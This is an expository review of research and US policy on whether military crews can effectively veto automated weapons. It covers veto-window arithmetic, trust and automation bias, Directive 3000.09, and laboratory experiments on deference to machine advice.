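# How troops respond to automation they cannot override: evidence from drills, experiments and operations

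## What it means to be unable to override a machine

A missile battery in automatic mode fires at whatever its computer classes as a threat unless someone in the crew halts it, and the crew may have only seconds to do so. The US Army's Patriot has such a mode. Suppose a battery like this is guarding an airfield when its radar picks up a fast object. The software labels the object a ballistic missile and starts a ten-second countdown. Everyone at the console knows where to find the key that stops the launch, but if they use it and the label is right, they may lose the airfield. If they do nothing and the object is an allied jet on its way home, they commit fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

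Whether the crew can really use that key is a question for human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Its researchers have studied soldiers, pilots and emergency teams who supervise systems that act faster than a person can check, or that take control from them. An override is any action by which a person stops, reverses or replaces what an automated system is doing. The veto window is the time between the machine showing what it will do and the action becoming irreversible. Operators have effective control when they, rather than the system, make the final decision in practice. A crew can have an override and still lack effective control, which is much more common than having no override.

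### The ten-level scale

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer as part of their work on how people at the surface could direct undersea robots. Researchers still call each step on this scale a level of automation. The scale is now usually given in this form:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
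|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts it or chooses another |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person approves | **Approve** |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | **Veto: approval has become veto** |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | **No veto from here on**; at most, reverse the action |
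| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The same, after asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to | The same, if informed |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

At level 5 the machine acts only if a person approves. Military writers call this being in the loop, and human factors researchers call it management by consent. At level 6 the machine acts unless a person stops it, which is called being on the loop, or management by exception. If the operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, a weapon at level 6 will fire, while one at level 5 will not.

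From level 7 up, nobody can veto an action before it starts, but someone may still be able to override it afterwards. A pilot can roll out of a turn that the autopilot has already begun, but a crew that learns of a missile launch after the fact can do much less about it.

Sheridan and Verplank originally described level 6 as a computer that informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". When Sheridan and two colleagues restated the scale in 2000, they specified only a restricted time. The change matters because a half-second veto window turns level 6 into level 7 in practice for the people at the console. Operators can lose control at level 5 too. An operator who has approved forty requests in a row without looking at them is formally in the loop, but the machine is making the decisions.

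A weapon's level of autonomy can also change. Some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them in semi-autonomous use, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). A new order could move such a weapon up the scale overnight with no change to its hardware.

The loop terms are also imprecise. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that they are not agreed legal categories, and that real control depends on the weapon's design, how a force uses it and whether an operator can intervene before the attack. The same article describes an attack on July 6, 2026, in which a Russian drone hit a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times reported that operators directed the drone to the gas station and that its software then selected the specific target,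 which investigators believe was a set of propane tanks. No single loop term describes an attack in which operators and software each made part of the targeting decision.

### Four ways to lose an override

Designers may provide no override control at all, though this is rare. Even the fighter-jet system that takes over to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground lets the pilot cancel the maneuver. The main exception is a munition in flight. Once a crew launches a fire-and-forget missile, which homes in on its target by itself, they often cannot call it back. US policy still counts such missiles as semi-autonomous, because a person picked the target before launch.

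Much more often, the control exists but the operator cannot use it. Commonly, the time allowed for a veto is too short, the operator lacks information, or orders or habit keep the operator from intervening.

Time is the easiest of these to reason about. The operator has to notice the warning, judge it and act within the veto window. Suppose the window is ten seconds, and the operator takes three to notice the warning, six to check the track against the flight schedule and one to press the key. The crew has just enough time. If the operator must also get a superior's agreement, or a second track appears during the check, the crew runs out of time. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any system at level 6. No window is long enough in every case, because the time a crew needs depends on how many decisions arrive at once and how hard each one is to check.

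An operator may also have the time and means to override a system but no information suggesting that they should. If the software has mistaken a jet for a missile and the screen shows only the word "missile", more time will not help the crew find the error unless they can ask someone else. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), an earlier version of the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, required the interface to be understandable to trained operators, give traceable feedback on system status and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Feedback on status is useful, but it is not evidence about the target. A battery can correctly report that it is in automatic mode, fully loaded and tracking when the object it is tracking is the wrong one.

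*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats opacity and brittleness as design problems that operators cannot be expected to solve, and argues that the conditions for oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service. That seems right for what the sensors collect and what the screen can display, but less clearly right for the crew's habits and orders, which a commander can change in an afternoon.

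Those habits and orders can themselves keep a crew from using an override that works. A commander may order the crew to leave the battery in automatic mode during a raid. Instructors may have taught the crew, explicitly or through their choice of drills, that the machine is right and that hesitation gets people killed. Mode confusion, which means acting on a mistaken belief about which operating mode the machine is in, can have the same effect, because an operator who thinks the battery is waiting for approval sees no need to veto anything.

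When volunteers in an experiment have a veto and do not use it, they may have too little time, have too little information or be deferring to the machine. A longer countdown would help only if they had too little time.

### Trust, reliance and awareness

Researchers distinguish between an operator's trust in a system and reliance on it. Trust is the belief that the system will do its job, as when a sentry expects a perimeter sensor to pick up any intruder. Reliance is behavior that depends on the system, such as the sentry's decision to stop walking the fence at night. The two often go together, but an operator can rely on a system without trusting it. A ship's gunner who thinks little of the automatic gun will still rely on it when a missile is five seconds out and no human could aim in time.

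Reliance is a poor measure of trust when people cannot override a machine, because they all rely on it whether or not they trust it. A researcher can infer something about people's trust from how often they refuse a machine, but only if they are able to refuse it. Otherwise, the researcher has to ask them what they think or find some other behavior to observe.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A drone operator with calibrated trust lets the software follow trucks across open desert but checks every track personally in a town, where the software keeps losing the trucks. The definition refers to the situation because a system with an excellent average record can still be bad at the particular task a crew faces.

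Automation bias is following a machine's wrong output, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The first is an error of commission, as when a battery officer fires on a friendly aircraft because the screen labels it hostile, although the speed and altitude on the same screen do not fit that label. The second is an error of omission, as when a sonar operator lets a submarine pass because the detection software gave no alert. Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting a machine's output even when it is right, as when a convoy commander ignores a correct warning of a roadside bomb because last week's warning was false. The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, with different machines or on different days. Correcting one can worsen the other; for example, training that dwells on the machine's mistakes may lead officers to reject good advice.

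Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a tank commander sees two vehicles on the left, recognizes them as enemy and expects them to reach the ford first. Awareness can fail at any of these stages. An operator may see every symbol on a radar screen and still not know what the battery is about to do. People who only monitor automation tend to lose awareness and skill, and the loss shows when they must step in. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, though it can affect someone who is still in the loop in the military sense.

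### What US policy requires

The main US rule on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced the November 2012 version. Its central requirement, as the department summarized it in a press release, is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

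The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 version used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so a computer cannot fill the role.

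This wording does not itself require a manual override for every action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that human judgment, in the directive's sense, is broader than manual control and covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who studies the airspace, sees that no friendly flights are due and puts a battery in automatic mode for an hour has exercised judgment, even though the battery may then fire several times without anyone approving a particular shot. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is. A crew probably could not work out from the phrase how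 many seconds it ought to have.

The directive also contains firmer requirements than that phrase. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further input from an operator. The department must also be able to disengage or deactivate deployed AI systems that show unintended behavior. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy, summarizes the directive as requiring that humans be able to intervene when a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways. This is an override in the ordinary sense, and it partly explains why weapons with no control at all are rare. But being able to shut a system down does not let a crew veto each shot. A crew could meet the requirement by switching off the battery after its first mistaken launch, which would be too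 late to save the aircraft.

Operators can misread what the directive permits, since even specialists have. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, describes an army colonel in charge of developing counter-drone technology who believed the policy forbade uses of autonomy that it allowed and expressly exempted.

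It is unclear whether the directive has changed in 2026. On June 5 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks a rapid revision posed to US troops and allies, and asked what safeguards would apply if it shortened testing or curtailed operators' judgment. The deadline passed on September 3, and that week a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump’s AI mandate*, still described the update as something the Pentagon had to get right. Congress may add its own rules through the annual defense bill, though the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes final passage as uncertain.

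The June memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Taken literally, this definition could include a system at level 7, because a person who learns what the machine has done can correct it next time.

Targeting doctrine has also changed. A revision the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes a human initiating actions in current practice and AI initiating them "with human monitoring" in future systems, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. On the scale, that is a step from level 5 or below to level 6 or above. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.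 The official was describing the present, so the statement is compatible with the doctrine's description of less human control in future systems.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also include the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. The argument is strong where human control is concerned, because if the software has determined what the crew sees, the person with the firing key may be approving a choice that is already hard to question.

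A 2021 Pentagon memo on responsible AI encourages real-time monitoring, and an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, provides some evidence of how closely developers follow this softer guidance. The office surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when a team may not yet have decided who will monitor the system. A usable override is also easiest to add at that stage.

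## Why supervision fails when the machine is faster: the theory

To veto a machine's action, an operator must notice it, understand it, decide that it is wrong and press the key before the veto window closes. Real review times vary widely, although the ten-second missile example gave each step a fixed length. An operator may clear one track in two seconds because it is plainly an airliner, then need forty seconds for the next because someone has to call another unit.

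### The arithmetic of a veto

A simple model, in which all figures are illustrative, gives a sense of how much this variation matters. Suppose review times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 seconds, so that short reviews are common and very long ones rare. The share of reviews finished within W seconds is then 1 − e^(−W/12), or about 34% for a five-second window. If operators notice 60% of the machine's errors in the reviews they finish, they stop 0.34 × 0.60, or about 20%, of all errors. The other 80% go ahead, even though the override works and the operator is trying to use it.

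| Veto window | Reviews finished in time | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 34% | 20% |
| 10 seconds | 57% | 34% |
| 30 seconds | 92% | 55% |
| 60 seconds | 99% | 60% |

Extra time helps a lot at first but then hardly at all, because these operators miss 40% of errors however long they look. Better displays or training could raise the detection rate, but even if it rose from 60% to 90%, operators would stop only 31% of errors in a five-second window.

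The model probably overstates how many errors operators stop when the window is short, since an exponential distribution allows for reviews that take almost no time. Suppose instead that every review needs at least three seconds for noticing the alert and pressing the key, and that the remaining time is exponential with a mean of nine seconds. The overall mean is still 12 seconds, but only 20% of reviews finish within five seconds, and operators stop 12% of errors.

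So far the operator has had one decision to review at a time. Someone who averages 12 seconds a review can complete five a minute, so if six decisions arrive each minute, the backlog grows by one a minute. After ten minutes, ten decisions are waiting, and a new one will wait two minutes. Under management by consent, the weapon does not fire until the crew approves, and the crew can see the requests pile up. Actions go ahead without review under management by exception, and there may be no visible queue to show the crew that it is falling behind.

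Queues form even when the operator can keep up on average. If decisions arrive at random moments, averaging four a minute, some will bunch together. For an operator who averages five reviews a minute, the standard queueing formula puts the average time from arrival to finished review at 1/(5 − 4), or one minute. If the operator took every decision in turn, only about 8% of reviews would finish within five seconds of the decision arriving. Skipping decisions whose window has closed would raise that share, but the skipped actions would still go ahead unreviewed.

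### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known theory of why supervisors struggle came from the study of industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who see operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which typically includes watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. The operators she had in mind could usually switch to manual control, so her argument concerns people who have an override but are badly placed to use it.

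Bainbridge argued that a computer following fully specified rules can decide faster than a person and weigh more factors, so nobody can check in real time that it is following those rules correctly. At best, a supervisor can judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why the supervisor's judgment should prevail when the two disagree. She called this kind of supervision an "impossible task". If a person must check each decision, she wrote, the computer has to work at a pace and by a method that the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient.

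Supervision can fail even when the machine is slow. Citing earlier vigilance research, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants have tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

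An operator also needs time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring and must suddenly act will have very little information to act on. Skills also fade with disuse, so a formerly expert operator may perform like a novice when taking over, at a moment that probably calls for more skill than usual. Her theory therefore predicts that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because they give operators the least practice.

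Bainbridge wrote that a process whose failures unfold within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. Applied to a weapon with a five-second window, her rule would mean that the designers cannot count the crew's veto as the main protection against a wrong shot.

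At the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) applied this line of thought to air defense in *The Human Side of Automation*. They described crews who had once operated their weapons directly and now supervised automated processes, and they sorted the resulting problems into loss of situation awareness and decay of skill. They wanted to keep the automation because they believed incoming threats had become too fast for crews to manage without it. They wanted the Army to treat supervision as a different job from operation, with its own training and selection methods, but admitted that in many settings, including air defense, nobody understood that job well.

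In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticize the field of human factors for treating people as components of a system. The veto arithmetic is open to the same criticism because it gives the operator a fixed 60% detection rate, like a part with a known failure rate. Real crews adapt as they learn which kinds of track the software gets wrong and check those first, which could raise the rate, or learn that checking rarely changes anything and stop.

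### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Bainbridge explained why people cannot supervise well. Other researchers asked why people who can choose whether to intervene choose wrongly. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided these errors into misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. They wrote that misuse leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and that disuse commonly comes from false alarms.

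False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose, again for illustration, that a warning system flags 99% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1% of friendly ones. If one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, the system will produce about ten false alarms for every true one. The crew might well start ignoring the alarms, even though the system classifies 99% of aircraft correctly.

Disuse of automation can also kill people. *Distrust of Automation* (2017), slides from the air safety investigators' society ASASI, supports this point with a Black Hawk helicopter accident in the Gulf of Mexico in June 2015 and the long delay in fitting aircraft with a system that prevents them from hitting the ground.

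Parasuraman and Riley defined use as the *voluntary* switching on or off of automation. A crew ordered to stay in automatic mode has no such choice, so misuse and disuse do not describe its position well. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. Abuse fits a crew without effective control much better, and places the error with whoever chose the window and wrote the orders. They added that abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse.

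In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) attributed misuse to trust that exceeds what the system can do, and disuse to trust that falls short. They distinguished calibration, the match between trust and capability, from resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows changes in capability. If jamming cuts a radar's accuracy from 99% to 70% and the crew's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether people trust particular functions or modes to different degrees. A crew might rightly trust a battery to track missiles but not to tell a missile from a jet.

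This theory predicts that crews will intervene more appropriately if they learn what the machine does well and badly. However, Lee and See cautioned that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions become behavior only if circumstances allow. They gave the example of an operator who trusts the automation and means to use it but has no time to switch it on. The more important case here is an operator who distrusts the machine and means to stop it but runs out of time. Calibration would then improve the operator's judgment of the machine but not change what it does.

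Supervision can also fail when people have ample time to intervene. Lee and See described the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. The crew could have corrected the course at any point.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The crew of the *Royal Majesty* may have trusted the navigation system too much. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris offered a further explanation for such cases in 1995. People who watch a machine do a task take in information passively, and understand less of it than people who actively do the task themselves. In their experiment, volunteers worked on a navigation problem with varying amounts of automated help, then had to manage without it. Their awareness of the situation and ability to take over suffered most when the automation had done everything, and less when it had done only part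 of the work. The theory predicts that a supervisor will be slow to step in even when they are watching the screen and trust the machine only as much as its reliability warrants.

People may also fail to notice that they have lost awareness. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a simulator study in which people covered about six kilometers with and without automated driving. Under automation they rated their own awareness higher, yet they took longer to react to hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. A crew that tells its commander it is keeping up with the machine could therefore be sincere but wrong.

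A simulated surveillance mission shows a similar loss in people who could override the automation. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, put 28 civilians with no pilot training in a simulator cabin, where they identified ships while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. They could redirect the aircraft at any time. One version of the automated pilot followed a fixed route and left them to steer around the weapons range of enemy ships, while another avoided the ships by itself. With many ships on the screen, the pass rate on a question testing their awareness was 70.3% when they had to steer and 44.4% when the automated pilot did. However, the question was about how many enemy ships had appeared in one group of trials and which quarter of the search area was emptiest in the other, so some of the gap may come from the questions.

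The avoidance software occasionally failed to find a safe path and flew the aircraft into range of enemy weapons without warning the participants, some of whom did not take over. Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance, which seems partly right, but people also have little reason to intervene when they aren't told of a failure. The more automated version still reduced damage to the aircraft overall, so a commander would have had a sound case for choosing it, even though it left people less aware.

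### Sense of agency

Some researchers study how handing work to machines can weaken people's sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions cause what happens. If operators do not feel that they are causing a launch, they may put less effort into preventing a wrong one, even when they understand the situation and have time to act.

The evidence that automation weakens people's sense of agency is stronger than the evidence about what follows from that loss. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) describes experiments with a gambling task in which each pump of a balloon raises both the reward and the chance that the balloon will burst. In one experiment, participants played at four levels of automation and rated their sense of agency after each trial. The level of automation explained about 39% of the variation in those ratings after accounting for stable differences between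 people. At higher levels, people felt less agency and pumped less. In the statistical analysis, the loss of agency accounted for the drop in pumping, and automation had no significant direct effect.

That analysis probably overstates the precision of its result because it treated each trial as a separate observation, although many came from the same person. It is also unclear what lower risk-taking would mean at a missile console, since vetoing a launch risks the airfield and allowing it risks a friendly pilot. An operator who became more cautious could veto more launches, allow more, or do nothing because that feels least like making a decision.

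### Does more automation make failures worse?

Most of these theories imply that more automation improves results while the machine works but worsens them when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested it with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more at any stage of a task, or if it took over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analyzing information.

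Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. A tau of +1 for performance would mean that performance improved with every step up in automation.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
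| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

The average results support the trade-off, but individual experiments vary. Of the nine that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that more automation made it worse, three found essentially no relationship, and one suggested the opposite. In these experiments, people took the task back when the automation stopped, so the results don't measure what happens when people cannot take it back.

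The harm seemed greatest when the machine moved from analyzing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this move, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis had run both. The team concluded that where such breakdowns matter, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) is consistent with this conclusion. In its simulated flying task, pilots who kept the final decision on weapon release responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation.

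Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the evidence came mostly from students doing simple tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and those four gave little support to the trade-off. More automation clearly improved routine performance in one, made it worse in another and had no significant effect in the other two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown. It found no effect, but a single study is weak evidence that experts are unaffected.

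Jamieson and Skraaning also drew on their own experiment, which they had not originally planned as a test of the lumberjack effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed nuclear operators worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, with a computerized aid that did varying amounts of the work. The operators' awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and they handled failures no worse than with less automation.

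In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, several members of the 2014 team, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied that this was not a fair test. They noted that the fault was in a plant valve and the aid never failed. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a faulty valve. With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The experimenters measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, but in an emergency operators need to know the current readings. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues considered it an open question whether the effect holds in complex workplaces.

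The objection about the valve is weaker for weapons than for nuclear plants. A battery can run exactly as designed and still fire on the wrong aircraft because its sensors supplied poor data. It would matter little to the crew whether a researcher classed that as a failure of the automation or of the sensors.

Evidence from other experts does not settle the matter. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested experienced operators on a realistic simulation of three levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings. A newer experiment, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), suggests that the degree of automation may matter less than which parts fail together. It gave people in simulated air traffic control a simple aid that highlighted aircraft and a more advanced one that detected conflicts between them. When the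 advanced aid failed, the simple one could help people catch the error if it was still reliable. If the simple aid failed too, people did worse, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention. Aids that share a sensor could easily fail together.

### Complacency or a sensible use of attention

Monitoring a reliable machine takes attention away from other work, though researchers often call supervisors complacent when they miss its errors. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once the automation had worked acceptably for a long time, and Parasuraman and Riley counted poor monitoring as a result of misuse. To see how much time monitoring can take, suppose an aid makes one error in 1,000 decisions and each check takes 12 seconds. An operator who checks every decision will spend 3 hours and 20 minutes per error, or about five and a half hours per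 error caught if they notice 60% of them. Looking away may be the better choice if the operator has other urgent work, but probably not if a single error would kill an aircrew.

Missing a failure therefore does not prove that an operator was complacent. A researcher would need a standard for how often the operator should have checked, given the stakes and the machine's record, and evidence that the operator checked less often than that.

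Studies of what people do with spare attention fit both accounts. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on partially automated cars. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. They may have been dangerously complacent, or they may have reasonably judged that the risk was low on a quiet road.

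Evidence on incentives leans toward the second account. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that much of the bias arose because people had no reason to check. However, the studies were few and differed in many ways, and a strong incentive does not help anyone stay alert through a long, uneventful watch.

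The two accounts imply different remedies. If operators are complacent, commanders should train them to check more and perhaps expose them to failures. If operators are allocating attention sensibly, more checking will take attention from other tasks, and it is better to make checks quicker or direct them to the cases most likely to be wrong. A very short veto window also makes looking away more reasonable, because an operator gains little from starting a review when two in three cannot be finished in time.

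### Distrust with no outlet

Theories of trust are least informative about people who distrust a machine but cannot stop it. In Parasuraman and Riley's scheme, distrust leads to disuse, but this is possible only if the operator can turn the machine off. Lee and See cited paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers, but those operators also had the option not to use them.

Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skills, but it also suggests that managers can keep operators from overriding a machine without changing their opinion of it. She also reported a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and had the added work of checking the computer. A crew that distrusts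 a weapon might likewise duplicate the weapon's judgments, using time the crew needs for other tasks.

The strain could be considerable. Bainbridge summarized a preliminary study of process operators by Ekkers and colleagues, which linked controllable processes to lower stress and better health, whether the control was manual or through adequate automation. Fast-moving processes were linked to higher stress and worse health. If the pattern holds for weapons crews, being unable to intervene would be hardest on those who think the machine performs badly. But the study found only correlations, and its subjects ran plants in peacetime.

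The theories differ on how a crew that cannot stop a launch would behave. Research on agency suggests that people may disengage once they feel they cannot affect the outcome. In Lee and See's account, distrust could more easily show up in other actions, because people still intend to protect themselves when one way of doing so is blocked. The crew can still ask another unit to confirm tracks, argue against using automatic mode or find a reason to keep the battery switched off.

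## Laboratory simulations of advice, veto and automatic action

In a simulator, an experimenter can take away a crew's veto without changing the pace of the raid or the number of tracks on the screen, which usually change too when a commander removes the veto. One group of volunteers might have to approve every launch, another might have a few seconds to stop each one, and a third might only be able to watch. Researchers have seldom included a group that can only watch, so most laboratory evidence about people who cannot override a machine is indirect, because it comes from volunteers who were able to override it.

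### Advice that people can reject

People keep the most control when the machine only advises them, at level 4 or below on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They can still follow bad advice, but no countdown forces them to.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people would follow a machine's advice about a missile strike. Volunteers played the operator of an armed drone that flew to 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds apiece, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to recall which symbol it had carried, with no time limit, and rate their confidence. A robot gave its opinion, the volunteers answered again, and then they chose whether to fire. To make them take the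 task seriously, the experimenters had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

The robot could not interpret the photographs. Its software made it disagree with the volunteer's first answer in half of the trials, whether that answer was right or wrong. Before the task, the robot told the volunteers that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment first with students in a laboratory and then with a broader group of US adults online.

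| | 135 students | 423 online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Changed their identification after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |

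After a disagreement, the online volunteers would have done better to toss a coin.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred to a life-sized humanoid in the room about as often as to the same robot on a screen. Online volunteers changed 67.9% of their identifications when an expressive humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Participants' uncertainty mattered more than the robot's appearance. Students who kept their answer after a disagreement had initially been about 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it. Volunteers who rated the robot as more intelligent also changed their answers more often.

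In both experiments, people were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that faulty advice from a machine may be more likely to dissuade people from a strike than to persuade them to make one. If so, faulty advice to a missile battery would be less of a danger to friendly aircraft than to the airfield behind it.

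Holbrook and colleagues call this behavior overtrust and point out that people might have concluded from so many disagreements that the robot was faulty. But the volunteers would have had difficulty telling whether it was. When two advisers with independent errors disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one is right, probably the more accurate one. If a volunteer is right with probability p and the robot with probability r, the chance that the robot is right when they disagree is r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]. For a volunteer who is right 72% of the time and a robot that is right 90% of the time, this is 78%, so the volunteer should switch. With the random robot, it is 28%, so the volunteer should keep the original answer.

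The online volunteers did think the robot was better at the task, rating it 3.78 on average on a five-point scale and themselves 2.85. Nobody told them whether their identifications were correct, so their only clue that they were wrong about the robot was how often it disagreed with them. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a 72% accurate volunteer about four times in 12, and the random one did so six times. But the 90% accurate robot would also disagree six or more times by chance in about one run out of six. The volunteers' trust was badly calibrated, but even a perfect tally of disagreements over the 12 trials would have given them only weak evidence against the robot.

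A trained crew would normally know more about its equipment than these volunteers knew about the robot. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble military target identification and was not especially stressful, and they call for tests with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. The deference is not limited to drones, since people also followed an unreliable robot during a mock fire evacuation in an earlier experiment that team member Alan Wagner worked on.

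In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman varied the form of an aid's advice and how often it was wrong. Eighteen people worked on a simulated command task in which they had to pick out the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. The aid was correct either 80% or 60% of the time. One version only supplied information, such as the distances between units. Three others recommended decisions, ranging from a full list of options to a single best choice.

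People were faster with correct help than without an aid. When the 80% reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only supplied information. With the 60% reliable aid, wrong recommendations and wrong information both hurt performance. Rovira and colleagues concluded that if designers cannot guarantee reliable recommendations, they should give users information or let them inspect the raw data.

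That advice also helps to explain the results of the drone experiment. The symbol was no longer in the photograph, so the volunteers could check the robot's answer only against a faint memory. An air defense crew whose screen shows only the word "missile" is in a similar position.

### Action only with approval

Management by consent works only if people notice which proposals they should refuse. It can look like the safest way to automate a weapon because a person who is unsure can withhold approval.

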